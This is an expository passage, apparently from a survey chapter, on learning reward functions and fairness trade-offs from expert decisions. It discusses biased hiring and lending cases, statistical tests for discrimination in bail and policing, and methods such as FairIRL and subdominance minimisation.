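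The program had one advantage over the selectors it replaced, which was that its penalties were explicit and gave the Commission concrete evidence. A readable reward is supposed to have the same advantage. But the penalties had been readable for years. Collier reports that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong, and that a junior administrator who raised the matter in 1984 was told to keep it confidential. Internal reviewers also noticed that names and places of birth affected the scores. Franglen assured them that these rules came from past admissions data and made little difference, but that data was itself biased.

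Researchers are building similar systems for medicine today. *The Role of Natural Language Processing in Graduate Medical Education* reviews models that use recommendation letters and descriptions of applicants' experience to predict which doctors will get interviews for specialist training, with moderate to high accuracy. As at St George's, this accuracy measures how well the model's predictions match the selectors' decisions.

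### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's experiment is better known, but it is weaker evidence about experts. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relies on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations, which rated candidates from one to five stars. The models learned from résumés Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men, and took account of about 50,000 terms.

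By 2015 the company had realized that its ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The models also gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that men used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

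Amazon made the models neutral towards the terms it had found, but could not guarantee that the models would not pick up others. Any of some 50,000 terms could act as a proxy for gender, in the same way that a postcode can act as a proxy for a protected trait. The models also often recommended unqualified people, and some results looked almost random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. It said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

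Dastin does not report what the models were trained to predict. If they were trained to predict whom Amazon's recruiters had hired, they may have inherited the recruiters' bias, as at St George's. If they were trained to find résumés resembling those the company usually received, they could have learned to prefer men because most applicants were men, even if every recruiter had been fair. The case shows how easily a system can find proxies for gender, but not how much of the bias came from experts.

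### A student lender in 2025

A more recent case resembles the loan example. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations settled with Massachusetts (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest had used algorithmic models to decide who could borrow and on what terms. The Attorney General alleged that the company had trained its models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions" and had failed to test them for disparate impact, meaning disproportionate harm to a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Massachusetts AG Reaches Settlement with Student Loan Company Earnest Operations LLC*, 2025).

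The alleged victims were Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. FBT Gibbons' *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* lists the company's manual underwriting alongside its models as a source of the alleged harm. If the allegations are right, the staff and the models trained on human decisions could have treated applicants unfairly in the same way.

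These remain allegations, because the matter was settled without a judge ruling on them. They do not establish how much worse the models treated anyone, or whether the human decisions used in training were biased as well as arbitrary. The difference matters because decisions that were only arbitrary would add noise, which by Cowgill's argument could even help a system that learned from repayment. According to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025), the settlement requires Earnest to develop and maintain a detailed governance structure for its models.

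## Finding out why an expert treated groups differently

A bank that fits a reward function to a loan officer's decisions may find a weight of −0.8 on membership in group B, but three different kinds of officer could have made those decisions.

One officer would rather not lend to group B. The bank should keep this preference out of any system it builds and stop the officer from acting on it. Another officer cares only about repayment but wrongly believes that group B is less likely to repay. Showing this officer the repayment figures may be enough, and a system can use the figures in place of the belief. A third officer asks every applicant about debts to relatives, which the application form leaves out, and members of group B have more of these debts. The bank should add the question to the form. If it only deletes the weight on group membership, its system will lend to people who can't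 afford to repay.

All three reasons can also apply to the same officer. Many combinations of aims and errors fit any record of decisions, so the bank needs evidence from outside the record to tell them apart.

### A weight that no doctor used

Suppose treatment A works better for patients with low blood pressure, treatment B works better for everyone else, and doctors always choose correctly. Low blood pressure affects 25% of group 1 and 50% of group 2, but the hospital's records don't include blood pressure.

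| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who receive treatment A | 25% | 50% |
| Odds of A against B | 1 to 3 | 1 to 1 |
| Logarithm of the odds | −1.1 | 0 |

Under noisy rationality, the log-odds of choosing one treatment over the other equal the difference in their rewards. IRL therefore gives membership of group 2 a weight of 1.1 in favour of treatment A. If B is newer and more expensive, the doctors seem to be withholding it from group 2, although no doctor considered a patient's group.

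Deleting the group from the records would not help. If the groups are the same size, 37.5% of all patients receive A, so a system that always picks the more likely treatment would give everyone B, which is wrong for a quarter of group 1 and half of group 2. Keeping the group is no better, because a patient in group 2 is equally likely to need either treatment. If the hospital records blood pressure, the weight on the group falls to zero and the system can treat everyone correctly.

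Benac and colleagues give a version of this example without the groups, in which 25% of all patients have low blood pressure. Ordinary IRL might conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. But the doctors may have been right every time, for a reason missing from the records. Which explanation is more plausible depends on whether one trusts the records or the doctors more.

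### Estimating how much information is missing

Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors acted well. Their method, minimum-perturbation IRL, finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctors' actions look optimal. It can't recover the missing information, but it estimates the least that could be missing if the assumption holds.

The method represents missing information as adjustments to the reward. Each episode, such as one patient's stay in hospital, has its own set:

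$$r_n(x,a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_k \kappa(x,\mu_k)\,z_{n,k,a}$$

Here *x* is the recorded situation, *a* is the action, and *r̄* is a reward that all episodes share. The numbers *z* are the adjustments for episode *n*. The function κ is 1 at a chosen point μ<sub>*k*</sub> and falls towards 0 further away, so each adjustment mainly affects similar situations. The fitting has two phases:

1. Set every adjustment to zero and fit the shared reward with maximum causal entropy IRL.
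2. Freeze the shared reward, and fit the adjustments to the actions it failed to explain, with a penalty on their size.

Because of this order, the adjustments account only for behaviour that the recorded data can't explain. Their average size is the estimate of how much is missing.

Benac and colleagues tested the method by hiding information. In the navigation tasks, a simulated traveller turned left or right at certain places depending on a hidden factor. The cancer task simulated monthly decisions about chemotherapy for a brain tumour. The intensive-care data came from real patients with low blood pressure, whose doctors could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. The table shows how often each model's choice matched the expert's. For navigation, it counts only the places where the hidden factor mattered.

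| Task and available information | Ordinary IRL | With adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns with the same hidden factor | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns with separate hidden factors | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer, all features but one | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer, time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
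| Cancer, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The sizes of the adjustments are more informative than the gains in accuracy, because the method fits each episode's adjustments to the same actions they are then used to explain. In the navigation tasks, the size roughly doubled when there were two hidden factors, but not when one factor controlled two turns. In intensive care, adding features only weakly related to treatment hardly changed the size, while adding all the recorded features cut it by more than half. The remaining 5.63 may reflect things doctors noticed at the bedside, but disagreements among doctors, or their mistakes, would also produce adjustments.

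The method can't tell these apart because it assumes that the experts were nearly optimal, so it can make a biased expert look competent. Suppose a loan officer turns down qualified immigrants. If the bank's files don't record who is an immigrant, the method would correctly find that one important fact about each applicant is missing, but that fact is whether the applicant is an immigrant. If the files do record it, phase 1 puts the officer's penalty for being an immigrant into the shared reward, and phase 2 leaves it there.

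### Comparing what happened afterwards

We can check whether the experts deserve that trust by looking at outcomes. The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares how often decisions succeed in each group. If a lender holds group B to a higher standard, members of group B who get loans should repay more often than other borrowers. The test doesn't require knowing what the officer saw in an interview, because that information has already affected who got a loan. The officer who held group B to a higher standard would fail this test, since 90% of group B's borrowers repaid, compared with 80% of group A's.

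But average success rates can mislead, as *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates. Suppose police search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time. It looks as if police use a lower threshold for Black drivers, although they use the same one for everyone. A lower threshold would show up in the success rate for drivers who only just meet it, but the averages also include drivers far above it.

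The other common method, the benchmark test, compares how often each group gets a favourable decision. It has the blood-pressure problem, because the groups may differ in ways the record omits.

In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), Gaebler and Goel proved that the two tests are much more reliable together. In their example, a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and 71% of borrowers repay in one group and 64% in the other. The outcome test alone suggests discrimination against the first group. But that group also gets loans more often, so the tests disagree and the evidence is insufficient to conclude that the bank discriminated.

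When one group's applicants get loans less often than another's but its borrowers repay more often, both tests indicate discrimination against it. Gaebler and Goel show that this conclusion is correct under one main assumption: as the estimated chance of repayment rises, group B's share of the applicants with that chance either never falls or never rises. One group is then generally the better risk. Suppose the minimum chance of repayment that the bank requires is no higher for group B than for group A. If B is the better risk, its applicants get loans at least as often as A's. If B is the worse risk, its borrowers repay no more often than A's. So if B gets loans less often and repays more often, the bank must require a higher chance of repayment from B.

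The assumption can fail when it is easier to tell good risks from bad ones in one group than in the other. Simoiu and colleagues describe police who search 71% of drivers in one group and find contraband in 39% of those searches, compared with 64% and 44% in a second group. The higher search rate and the lower success rate both suggest a lower bar for searching the first group. Police would produce these numbers if they searched drivers in the first group at a 30% chance of contraband and drivers in the second at 35%. They would also produce them with bars of 30% and 25%, if guilty and innocent drivers in the second group are easier to tell apart, and in that case they discriminate against the second group. This could happen if innocent drivers in the first group expect unfair treatment and look as nervous as guilty ones. A loan officer who reads immigrants' files carelessly would cause a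 similar problem for a bank.

Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption with data on online loans, law students, criminal defendants and police stops. It held approximately in all four, though they had to estimate the risks from incomplete records. They then applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 Californian agencies and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

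Simoiu and colleagues instead estimate the bars directly, by modelling how risk varies among drivers of each race in each police department. Using 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, they found that the ordinary outcome test can mislead in practice as well as in theory. Gaebler and Goel object that this approach is sensitive to the exact form of the model.

Even a reliable outcome test can't distinguish a preference from a mistaken belief, because a loan officer who underestimates group B's chances of repaying acts like one who deliberately holds that group to a higher standard.

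### Judges who receive cases almost at random

When cases are assigned almost at random, researchers can estimate what would have happened to people who received an unfavourable decision if the decision had gone the other way. New York City's bail judges work on a rota, so chance largely determines which judge a defendant sees within a given courtroom and type of shift. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used this to study 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013. In the same court and at the same time, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants.

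Some of that gap could come from differences in the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant misses a court date or is arrested again before trial. Arnold and colleagues therefore wanted to compare defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. In an invented example, one judge hears the cases of 100 white and 100 Black defendants:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
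| Would not commit misconduct | 70 | 60 |
| of whom released | 63 (90%) | 51 (85%) |
| Would commit misconduct | 30 | 40 |
| of whom released | 18 (60%) | 22 (55%) |
| All released | 81 | 73 |

The overall gap is 8 points. Between defendants who would behave the same way, the gap is 5 points, which Arnold and colleagues call disparate impact. The other 3 points come from the difference in risk.

The court knows that 18 of the 81 released white defendants committed misconduct, but not how many of the 19 detained ones would have. If it knew that 30% of all 100 white defendants would commit misconduct, it could work out the rest of the column. The other 70 would not commit misconduct, and 63 of them were released, so their release rate would be 63/70, or 90%.

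All judges see about the same mix of defendants, so if one judge released everyone, the misconduct rate in each group of that judge's defendants would show the group's average risk. No judge releases everyone, so the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate, and extended the curve to a release rate of 100%. Their most cautious estimate put the average risk at 35% for white defendants and 44% for Black defendants.

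With those figures, disparate impact accounts for 4.2 of the 6.8 points, or 62% of the gap. Two other ways of extending the curve gave 5.4 points. The exact curve matters little, because the difference in risk would have to be 17 points, nearly twice the estimate, to explain the whole gap. About 87% of judges released Black defendants less often than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

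Comparing only defendants with similar charges and criminal records reduces the estimated disparate impact by 0.7 points. But this adjustment can hide discrimination that works through the criminal record, for example if police arrest Black people more readily. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders discriminate by refusing loans in certain neighbourhoods. Comparing only applicants from the same neighbourhood would not detect this discrimination.

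Arnold and colleagues then used a more detailed model, with stronger assumptions, to investigate the causes. They found evidence of racial bias, which they define to include both preferences and inaccurate stereotypes, and of statistical discrimination, which means judging people partly by accurate information about their group. Statistical discrimination is another possible reason for a negative weight, and outcome tests can't detect it. Bail judges aren't allowed to discriminate by race, even when race helps predict risk. The estimates take each group's potential for misconduct as given, although heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods may have raised the number of rearrests.

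### Detecting mistaken predictions

A judge who detains too many people from one group may dislike them, may know something about them that the record omits, or may predict their behaviour badly. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test for the last of these. It checks whether any combination of preferences and private information could explain the judge's decisions if the predictions were accurate. If none could, the judge is making systematic prediction mistakes.

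The test checks whether the judge has ranked people in the wrong order. Suppose that, among defendants of the same race and age, lenient judges release 96 out of every 100 who have no criminal record, and 10 of those released fail to appear in court. Even if the other 4 would also have failed to appear, the total is at most 14. A stricter judge who sees the same mix of defendants releases 60, of whom 6 fail to appear. Therefore, at most 8 of the 40 people this judge detains (20%) would have failed to appear.

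Suppose the same judge releases some defendants who have missed court before, and 35% of them miss court again. The judge could detain some of these people, release the same number of the detained ones, and have fewer missed hearings. No attitude to race or age could justify the original choice, because everyone in the comparison is of the same race and a similar age. Private information can't justify it either, because the two percentages describe the people the judge actually released and detained, whatever information the judge used to choose them.

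In general, Rambachan shows that decisions about whom to release are consistent with accurate predictions if and only if, for every group *g* that the judge may want to treat differently,

$$\max_x \mu_1(g,x) \;\le\; \min_x \bar\mu_0(g,x)$$

Here *x* stands for the other recorded facts, μ<sub>1</sub> is the failure rate among released defendants, and μ̄<sub>0</sub> is the highest possible failure rate among detained ones. The test needs two assumptions. The researcher has to specify which characteristics may affect the judge's preferences, because otherwise a separate preference for every kind of defendant could explain any decision. The researcher also needs a limit on the unseen failure rates, because otherwise the judge might have perfect private information about everyone.

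In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases from 2008 to 2013. If the judges' preferences could depend on defendants' race and age, at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to appear. If preferences could instead depend on race and whether the charge was a felony, at least 32% did. The judges treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike.

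These percentages include a correction for testing many judges. Without it, 12 judges failed the test that allowed for preferences about race and age. For 9 of them, the strongest evidence of a mistake came from cases with Black defendants. This suggests that bad predictions may contribute to racial disparities, but it doesn't measure how much.

A judge can fail the test without mispredicting anything. For example, a judge could fail because they are reluctant to jail single parents, who may also find it harder to get to court. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore describe their result as a joint test of the judges' predictions and of the assumptions about the judges' preferences. They warn that New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019.

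The test can also miss a mistaken belief about a whole group. A judge who overestimated every Black defendant's risk by the same amount would still rank Black defendants correctly and could pass. A judge who predicted risk accurately but wanted to detain more Black defendants could also pass.

### Testing whether experts know more than the record

Researchers can test separately whether an expert had useful private information. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied advisers at Georgia State University who had an algorithm to warn them about students at risk. An adviser may learn things that are not in the algorithm's data. For example, one student had a medical condition that made it hard to walk long distances, so the adviser helped plan a schedule with classrooms close together.

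The researchers analysed 3,507 meetings with 424 students, and tested 20 kinds of help that advisers could give:

1. Pair students whose administrative records are nearly identical.
2. For each pair, swap the advisers' actions with a probability of one half, and repeat this to create many artificial datasets.
3. Check whether the real actions are more closely associated with the students' later results than the swapped ones are.

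If the advisers had no relevant information beyond the records, and their help had no effect, the swaps should make no difference. The swaps did make a difference for five kinds of help, which together made up two-thirds of the advisers' actions. Schechtman and colleagues therefore estimate that two-thirds of the actions were potentially based on expert knowledge.

The word "potentially" is needed because the help itself may have changed the results. Students who already planned to return may also have been more likely to ask for a schedule. Three of the five kinds of help were associated with worse results, perhaps because advisers gave that help to students in trouble. Schechtman and colleagues proved that this can't be determined from records of actions and results, so they also read the advisers' notes, which showed advisers responding to financial problems, career plans and personal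 circumstances.

A bank would have to adapt the test, because it sees repayment only for applicants it approved. It could ask officers to rate each applicant, then test whether the ratings predict repayment among approved applicants with nearly identical files. If they do, the officers know something useful, but they could still be holding immigrants to a higher standard.

### What to check before calling a weight a bias

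1. **Check that the weight is real.** Fit a separate noise level for each group, and calculate how many other weights fit the record nearly as well.
2. **Collect what the file omits.** Ask the experts what else they consider, record it for a new batch of decisions, and fit the reward again. If the weight disappears, check that the new information really predicts the outcome, because an irrelevant requirement can also exclude a group.
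3. **Find outcomes for people the experts turned down.** Assigning cases to experts at random makes it possible to estimate these. A bank could also approve a small random sample of borderline applicants, or find out whether people it refused repaid other lenders.
4. **Compare both decisions and outcomes.** Fewer approvals and better repayment together suggest a higher bar, provided that the experts find both groups about equally easy to judge. If the two comparisons disagree, look for better evidence.
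5. **Compare people who would have had the same outcome.** Do this with and without controls such as neighbourhood. If a control shrinks the gap, find out whether the bias works through it.
6. **Look for wrong rankings within each group.** These indicate prediction mistakes that a preference about the group can't explain.
7. **Ask the experts for predictions.** Use past cases with known outcomes, and hide those outcomes from the experts. Predictions that are too pessimistic about one group point to a mistaken belief. If the predictions are accurate but the experts still demand more from that group, a preference is more likely.
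8. **Show the experts the correct figures and examine their next decisions.** If the gap closes, a mistaken belief probably caused it. If it stays open, check that the experts believed the figures before concluding that they prefer one group to the other.

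## Learning a fairness trade-off from demonstrations

A system can also learn fairness from experts' decisions. Blandin and Kash imagine a university admissions board known for treating applicants fairly. Its members must balance accuracy against several measures of fairness, which usually can't all hold at once, as Kleinberg and colleagues proved. The members probably couldn't write that balance down as a formula. Blandin and Kash propose inferring it from the board's past decisions and applying it in settings where nobody has yet worked out a fair balance.

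Suppose a bank can choose among three lending policies:

| Policy | Correct decisions | Gap between the groups' approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 80% | 20 points |
| Intermediate | 76% | 5 points |
| Equal rates | 70% | 0 points |

None of these policies beats another in both columns. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) studies the set of decision rules with this property, which economists call the Pareto frontier. Officers who choose the intermediate policy reveal roughly what a smaller gap is worth to them. They give up 4 points of accuracy to narrow the gap by 15 points, so each point of the gap is worth at least 0.27 points of accuracy to them. They don't give up another 6 points to close the last 5, so each point is worth at most 1.2.

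### A reward for a whole set of decisions

Blandin and Kash call their method FairIRL. Its reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and fairness measures, for example

$$R = w_1 R_{\text{accuracy}} + w_2 R_{\text{demographic parity}} + w_3 R_{\text{equal opportunity}}$$

The first term is the share of correct decisions. The second is minus the gap between the groups' approval rates, and the third is minus the same gap among qualified people. The weights represent the expert's trade-off.

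Each decision is a one-step process, as in the loan model. There, IRL with features of single applications made the same decisions as a clone. But a gap in approval rates can only be measured across applications, so FairIRL calculates its features from the whole set of decisions, which is why it can behave differently from a clone.

The best policy for a given set of weights now depends on all the decisions together. FairIRL finds it with a linear program that solves for the share of each kind of applicant to approve. The gap |*a* − *b*| between two groups' rates is not linear in these shares, but −|*a* − *b*| is the smaller of *a* − *b* and *b* − *a*, so the program can replace it with a variable that must not exceed either. This works only if the rates have fixed denominators, such as the number of qualified people in each group. It fails for predictive parity, which compares the share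 of approved people in each group who turn out to be qualified, because the denominator is then the number of approvals, which depends on the policy.

The rest of FairIRL is close to Abbeel and Ng's loop, with classifiers in place of policies. In each round, it finds the weights that separate the expert's features from those of all the learner's classifiers by the widest margin, and adds the best classifier for those weights. It uses 12 features: accuracy, three comparisons between the groups, and eight rates for the separate groups, such as each group's approval rate. FairIRL stops when the margin is small enough or begins to grow, and keeps the weights from the round with the smallest margin.

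A growing margin suggests that the learner has begun to outperform the expert on the expert's own objectives. In the experiments, the margin settled within 15 rounds.

FairIRL also has to hide the outcomes from the learner. Suppose ten applicants have identical files and seven of them will repay. An officer who approves all ten makes three mistakes that nobody could have avoided by reading the files. A learner with access to the outcomes could approve only the seven. Compared with that policy, the officer would seem to have approved three defaulters on purpose, and FairIRL would have to fit weights that explain this supposed choice. Blandin and Kash therefore require the learner to treat people with identical records the same, regardless of their outcomes.

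This constraint assumes that the expert knew nothing beyond the records. If the officer had interviewed the ten applicants and picked out most of the seven, no policy that satisfies the constraint could match the officer's accuracy.

### Tests on income and housing data

Blandin and Kash used four fairness algorithms as experts. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting people's incomes, FairIRL inferred these weights:

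| Algorithmic expert's aim | Inferred weights |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | A prominent weight on demographic parity |
| Equal opportunity | A high weight on equal opportunity |
| Equalized odds | Extreme weights on equal opportunity and on equal true negative rates |
| Prediction errors within a limit for each group | No distinct pattern |

The researchers ran 25 trials, each with a new random sample of 25,000 records. They used 40% of each sample to train the experts, 30% for the demonstrations, and 30% to test the results. The protected attribute was race, categorized as white or non-white. For comparison, they also trained a clone to predict each expert's decisions.

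On new records from the Adult dataset, FairIRL matched the first three experts' levels of fairness more closely than the clone did. None of FairIRL's features represents the fourth expert's aim, and it matched that expert slightly less closely than the clone did. On some measures, FairIRL was fairer than the expert it had learned from.

The second test used a larger income dataset, divided by state. FairIRL learned its weights from decisions about people in Massachusetts, then used them to train a classifier for Mississippi, where incomes are much lower. This classifier generally came closer than the clone to the results of experts trained on Mississippi data, especially when the expert put fairness ahead of accuracy. The main exceptions were predictive parity and its counterpart for negative decisions, which the linear program can't represent.

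In the third test, the weights came from the Adult data and the new task was to predict whether a Boston district had high property values. The protected attribute was whether the district had an above-median share of Black residents. A clone can't be used for this task, because it takes income records as input and the housing data have different columns. FairIRL performed much like the demographic parity and equal opportunity experts trained on the housing data, and reasonably well for the other two experts.

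These results show that FairIRL can often detect which standard measure an algorithm is optimizing and apply it elsewhere. But anyone who knew that an expert was aiming for demographic parity could have applied it to the housing data without IRL. The method would be most useful for human experts, whose aims nobody can read from a program, but Blandin and Kash did not test it on any. A board's trade-off may also be less consistent than an algorithm's, or involve considerations that the 12 features do not capture.

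Blandin and Kash acknowledge that if the expert is biased, FairIRL may learn the bias. The effect would depend on the form the bias takes. A negative weight on one group's approval rate would make a system push that rate down in every new setting. A negative weight on demographic parity would reward a gap in either direction, because the measure doesn't depend on which group is ahead. In a new town, the system might therefore favour the group that the expert had mistreated.

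### Whether the trade-off carries over

FairIRL applies only the learned reward weights to a new dataset, and Abbeel and Ng's theorem guarantees nothing about those weights. Blandin and Kash list the ambiguity of the reward among the limitations of their work.

The officers who chose the intermediate policy valued a one-point reduction in the gap at between 0.27 and 1.2 points of accuracy. Suppose another town offers a choice between 85% accuracy with a 15-point gap and 78% accuracy with a 3-point gap. The second policy is better only if a one-point reduction is worth more than 7/12, or about 0.58, points of accuracy. The officers' value could be above or below 0.58, so their earlier choice doesn't determine which policy they would choose here.

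FairIRL's overlapping features add another ambiguity. Leaving groups aside, suppose half of the applicants in the original data would repay. Accuracy then equals the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, so a reward for accuracy and a reward for that average explain the same decisions equally well. In a town where 90% would repay, the two rewards can rank policies differently. Approving everyone there is 90% accurate but scores only 50% on the average, because its true negative rate is zero. A more careful policy that gets 70% of repayers and 70% of defaulters right scores 70% on both measures, so it ranks below approving everyone on accuracy but above it on the average.

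FairIRL also needs outcomes from the new setting to calculate accuracy and equal opportunity. A bank entering a new market would first need repayment records from that market, which might cover only people other lenders had approved.

Even a correctly inferred trade-off may not suit the new setting. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), participants chose between fairness and other goals in several scenarios. When fairness conflicted with accuracy, they favoured the most accurate option except in the jobs scenario. When it conflicted with security, they favoured the highest security in the prison and mortgage scenarios. Professionals making real decisions may choose differently, but these answers are a reason to doubt that weights learned from hiring would suit mortgages.

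The trade-off may also depend on who provides the demonstrations. *Whose preferences?* asked people how a content moderation system should treat pairs of comments that mention different groups. Their answers differed significantly by race, age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity. A bank could therefore learn a different idea of fairness from one team of officers than from another. *Learning from Diverse Experts* addresses differences between experts more generally. It infers a separate reward with several components for each expert and then reconciles the rewards, though someone must still decide how much each expert's view should count.

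Other recent work asks people to compare options. In *Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins*, Masti, Basciani and colleagues (2025) infer a fairness objective from people's choices between pairs of feasible decisions. The method is intended for digital twins, computer models of real systems that increasingly make decisions about those systems. *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* also learns from preferences, but its "human teachers" are simulated, with flaws such as short-sightedness. It treats fairness as a balance among several objectives, which need not involve groups of people.

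None of these studies ran a direct test, which would infer a trade-off from a respected board's real decisions, apply it to a different kind of decision, and ask the board's members whether they accept the results.

### Beating every demonstration at once

One way to avoid choosing a trade-off is to outperform human decisions on every measure. In *Superhuman Fairness*, Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023) train a system to do this for several measures of accuracy and fairness. This may be possible because human decisions are noisy, so they are often worse on every measure than they need to be.

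Here a demonstration is a whole batch of decisions, since a single decision has no approval gap. The method compares the system with each demonstration using a quantity called subdominance. If *f*<sub>*k*</sub> is the system's score on measure *k*, *f̃*<sub>*k*</sub> is the demonstration's score, and lower scores are better, then

$$\text{subdominance} = \sum_k \big[\alpha_k (f_k - \tilde f_k) + 1\big]_+$$

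The brackets with a plus sign replace negative numbers with zero. A measure therefore adds nothing once the system beats the demonstration on it by a margin of at least 1/α<sub>*k*</sub>. In an invented example, an officer's decisions have an error rate of 20% and an approval gap of 10 points. If α is 0.5 per point of error and 0.25 per point of the gap, the margins are 2 and 4 points.

| System | Error rate | Approval gap | Subdominance from errors | Subdominance from the gap | Total |
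|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 12 points | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 19% | 5 points | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 18% | 6 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |

System A is the most accurate, but its gap is wider than the officer's. System B beats the officer on both measures, though only narrowly on errors. System C beats the officer by the full margin on both, and its subdominance is zero. The margins make it more likely that the system will still beat the officer on new cases.

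Training minimizes the average subdominance over all the demonstrations. Once the system beats a demonstration by the full margin on some measure, that demonstration stops influencing training on that measure. Careless or unfair batches therefore lose their influence early, while the best ones continue to shape the system. When a learner matches feature expectations instead, every bad demonstration worsens the average it has to match. Syed and Schapire's method can also improve on the expert, but it compares the learner only with the expert's average.

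The method sets the values of α during training. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) warn that if every α is zero, every term equals 1 whatever the system does, so the system learns nothing. They suggest keeping α above zero or starting from a policy that is already reasonable.

They also proved a guarantee for people who aim for acceptable results rather than the best ones. If a system's subdominance to a demonstration is zero, it is at least as good as the demonstration on every measure, and therefore under any non-negative weights. A demonstrator who found the demonstration acceptable must then find the system's behaviour acceptable too. The guarantee doesn't require knowing the person's weights or standards, which may change with experience or tiredness. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues used human and synthetic demonstrations of tasks such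 as landing a simulated spacecraft, but did not study fairness. In lending, the guarantee would cover what the loan officer finds acceptable, but applicants might have higher standards.

Memarrast and colleagues tested their method on the Adult data and on COMPAS records, using demonstrations from synthetic decision-makers, and added noise to the demonstrations in some tests. Their system beat between 96% and 100% of the demonstrations on all measures at once. On COMPAS without noise, two older methods that adjust a classifier's decisions after training also beat all the demonstrations, so that test does not distinguish the new method from those two. One of the figures for Adult must be wrong, because the paper reports beating 94% of demonstrations on one measure but 96% on all measures at once.

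The approach depends on the experts being well-intentioned, as Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge. If they aren't, outperforming them is a weak standard. If every officer at a bank has a 30-point gap in approval rates between groups, a system with a 25-point gap does better than all of them on that measure but still treats the groups very differently.

Memarrast and colleagues argue that a system that often outperforms people on all relevant performance and fairness measures may justify replacing them in many tasks. That argument depends heavily on which measures count as relevant. A system could do worse than the officers on a measure the designer left out, such as errors among Black women, and its subdominance would still be zero. Selective labels can also distort the comparison of accuracy.

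Blandin and Kash also point out that, unlike FairIRL, minimizing subdominance does not recover what the demonstrators were aiming for, so it yields no weights to carry to a new setting. A bank would need new demonstrations for each kind of decision, but it would avoid relying on weights that the old demonstrations could not determine.

### Inferring how much someone values other people's welfare

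Fairness can also mean giving weight to other people's interests. *Inference of Intrinsic Rewards and Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) gives the example of a parent who plays bad chess moves so that a child can enjoy winning. An observer who assumed the parent only wanted to win would conclude that the parent was a poor player.

They assume that each agent has a reward of its own, *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, and a fairness level, λ<sub>*i*</sub>. In a group of *n* agents, agent *i* maximizes

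$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne i} r_k$$

A selfish agent has λ = 0, and an agent with λ = 1 values the others' average reward as much as its own. An agent with a negative λ wants the others to do badly. If one action gives the agent 2 and its partner 0, and another gives the agent 1 and its partner 3, the agent prefers the second when 1 + 3λ > 2, or λ > 1/3.

That calculation requires knowing what each agent enjoys. A cook who lets a colleague serve the soup may be generous or may dislike serving. To separate these explanations, Villin and Dimitrakakis observe the same agents with different partners. Each pair settles into its own pattern of behaviour, so an explanation that fits one pair's behaviour may not fit another's.

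They tested this in a simulated kitchen with 390 possible states, where two cooks at a time prepared and delivered tomato soup. Three simulated agents had hidden fairness levels of 0, 0.5 and 1. The estimates were uncertain at first but approached the true levels as demonstrations accumulated. With only two agents, and therefore only one possible pair, the estimates were worse than random guesses even after many demonstrations.

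The tests made the problem easier by giving every agent the same individual reward, which depended only on its own actions, and by letting the learner know how the kitchen worked. Even so, only one of the methods compared on small random games consistently separated fairness from the agents' individual rewards.

The model also describes group bias poorly, because it applies the same λ to everyone. It would need two values of λ to describe a loan officer who cares about the welfare of local applicants but not of immigrants. With one value, it can describe only how generous the officer is overall.

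### Fairness over a course of treatment

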